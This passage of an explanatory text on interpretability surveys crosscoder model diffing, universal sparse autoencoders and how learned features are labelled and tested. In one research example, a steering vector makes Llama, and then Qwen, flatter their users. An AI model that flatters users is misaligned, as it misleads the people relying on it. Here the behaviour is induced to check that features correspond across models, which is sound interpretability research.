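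Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this measure can indicate differences that do not exist. They compared the language model Gemma 2 2B before and after it was trained as a chatbot. The original crosscoder keeps its list sparse by adding a penalty proportional to $a_k(\lVert d_k^A\rVert + \lVert d_k^B\rVert)$. This penalty causes two problems.

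One is shrinkage, where the penalty on length makes the crosscoder underestimate a feature's strength. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and a true strength of 1 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, so $\Delta$ should be 0.75. With a penalty of 2 per unit of length, the learned strength $s$ for the base model minimises $(1 - s)^2 + 2s$, which gives $s = 0$. For the chat model, it minimises $(2 - s)^2 + 2s$, which gives $s = 1$. The measured $\Delta$ is then 1, so the feature looks new to the chat model even though the base model has it at half the strength.

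The penalty also fails to favour one shared feature over two separate copies. If both vectors have length 1, a shared feature adds $2a_k$ to the penalty. A base-only copy and a chat-only copy add $a_k$ each, so the total is the same. Minder and colleagues found pairs of such copies pointing in exactly the same direction.

The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only. Minder and colleagues checked these by measuring how well each one could help rebuild the base model's activations, and found that many were also present in the base model. Both problems were largely fixed by BatchTopK, a different sparsity rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations per batch of text. It puts no direct penalty on length, and two copies of a feature use up more of the fixed number than one shared feature does. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adopts BatchTopK for the same reason. The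 features that passed the check included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

### Networks with different designs

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to language models with different architectures, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. To check that the shared features correspond, they took a vector that makes Llama flatter its user and translated it into Qwen's activations through those features. Adding the translated vector made Qwen flatter its user in a very similar way.

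Crosscoders are biased towards shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both networks lowers the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this by reserving some features for each network and fixing their vectors for the other network at zero. In tests on artificial data, this version recovered more true differences but also produced more false ones. On the real models, it found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening either feature changed the model's answers as expected.

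The number of reserved features does not measure how different the networks are, because two identical networks would get the same number, and those features would be either inactive or spurious. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of their "exclusive" features did not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend the method only for finding candidates to test. The results also vary between training runs. The feature for the Party's positions appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and narrower ones about subjects such as Taiwan in two or three.

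The usual three groups of features may not appear. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, and found no clear division into shared and exclusive features.

### Do the networks use a feature on the same images?

A crosscoder gives both networks the same feature activations, so it can't show whether a feature would respond to the same inputs in each network separately. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder that allows this comparison. At each training step, it encodes the activations of one randomly chosen network and uses the resulting features to rebuild the activations of every network. After training, a user can encode each network's activations for the same image and compare the features.

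Thasarathan and colleagues trained 6,144 features on three vision networks, DinoV2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer. If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's appearances that come from network $i$, they measure evenness by

$$-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log p_i.$$

The score is 1 when a feature is active equally often in all three networks and about 0.63 when its activity is split evenly between two. The scores clustered around 1 and 0.6, with over 1,000 features near 1.

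Equal frequency is weak evidence of a shared concept, because a feature could be active on 500 image patches in each network without any patch in common. A stricter test counts how often all three networks activate a feature on the same patch. This happened 50 to 80 per cent of the time for the top 100 or so features, but the average was only 27 to 34 per cent, depending on the network. Features active only in DinoV2 included several for converging lines and other perspective cues.

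Only 23 to 38 per cent of the features in the common dictionary closely matched a feature from an autoencoder trained on just one of the three networks. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training discovers concepts that separate training misses. The low match rate may also reflect ordinary variation between training runs. Comparing two autoencoders trained separately on the same network would help to measure that variation.

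### Labels for features

A feature in any of these dictionaries is only a number in a list until somebody labels it. Words don't need labels, so when LIME reports that "Posting" counts towards atheism, the reader knows which part of the input is meant. A feature's label, such as "the text is in French", is a second explanation, and it can be wrong even if the feature's weight is right.

The standard way to name a feature is to run the language model over a large collection of text, find the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and ask another language model to summarise what they have in common. The summary can easily be too broad. For example, one Gemma 3 feature on Neuronpedia, a public website of learned features, has the label "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the most active token in its top passages is always "forever".

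A common way to score a label is detection, in which a language model reads the label and some passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiments, these predictions were right about 88 per cent of the time on average. But this test can give high scores to labels that are too broad. Suppose the "forever" feature is active in one passage out of 10,000, and its label fits all of those passages and a tenth of the others. On a test with 50 active and 50 inactive passages, predictions based on the label would be right for all 50 active passages and 45 of the inactive ones, a score of 95 per cent. But in ordinary text, only about one in 1,000 passages that fit the label would activate the feature. Using inactive passages about similar subjects would make the test harder.

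Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, generate labels without example passages. They add a feature's vector to the activations of a language model and train the model's later layers to describe it. They train on up to 48,000 features with existing labels from Neuronpedia, filtered for quality. For features outside the training data, the best version's labels agreed with the existing ones 52.3 per cent of the time in a broad sample and 56.1 per cent in a more strictly filtered one. Agreement was 80.5 per cent for features near the start of the dictionary, which the autoencoder's training prioritises. Without the training on labelled features, the same model's labels agreed only 1 to 3 per cent of the time, so this training clearly taught it to interpret the vectors.

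Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is not the same as accuracy, because the reference labels come from top passages. For the "forever" feature, their model's label was "forever", which fits the evidence better than the reference label does. The model may also have learned some mistakes from its training labels. Results were much worse in later layers. With 24,000 training labels, agreement on the broad sample fell from 51.0 per cent at layer 16 to 26.7 per cent at layer 53.

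### What a feature does when it is active

An accurate description of the passages that activate a feature may not describe the feature's effect on the model's output. In GPT-OSS-20B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature that their automatic method had labelled "OpenAI". When they strengthened it, the model generated text identifying itself as ChatGPT.

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) look for such effects in the network's weights. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activations with a vector for that token. Comparing a feature's vector with the same token vectors shows which tokens the feature promotes. One feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, those tokens have similar embeddings, and its effect is concentrated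 on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24.0 per cent of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6 per cent in the 9B model met all three conditions.

Those percentages depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set so that half the features in one chosen layer would pass each condition. The conditions are also narrow. A feature for French text might promote "le", "que" and "dans", and its meaning would be clear even though the words are spelled differently. The percentages therefore don't show that three quarters of features have no meaning. The classification seems reliable, since a language model that judged the token lists without seeing the results agreed with it at an average of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

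Liu and Deng then switched off semantic features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than switching off a comparable non-semantic feature did. That result is nearly guaranteed in late layers, because a feature's vector passes through few more steps before the model scores the tokens.

More surprisingly, switching off features identified from the weights as narrowing a token's attention in the next layer to a few other tokens changed the attention pattern far more than switching off comparable features, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161. The top passages for such a feature might all be about cooking, and the label "cooking" might then score well on detection, but a reader could not tell from the label that the feature affects the prediction by changing which earlier words the model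 uses.
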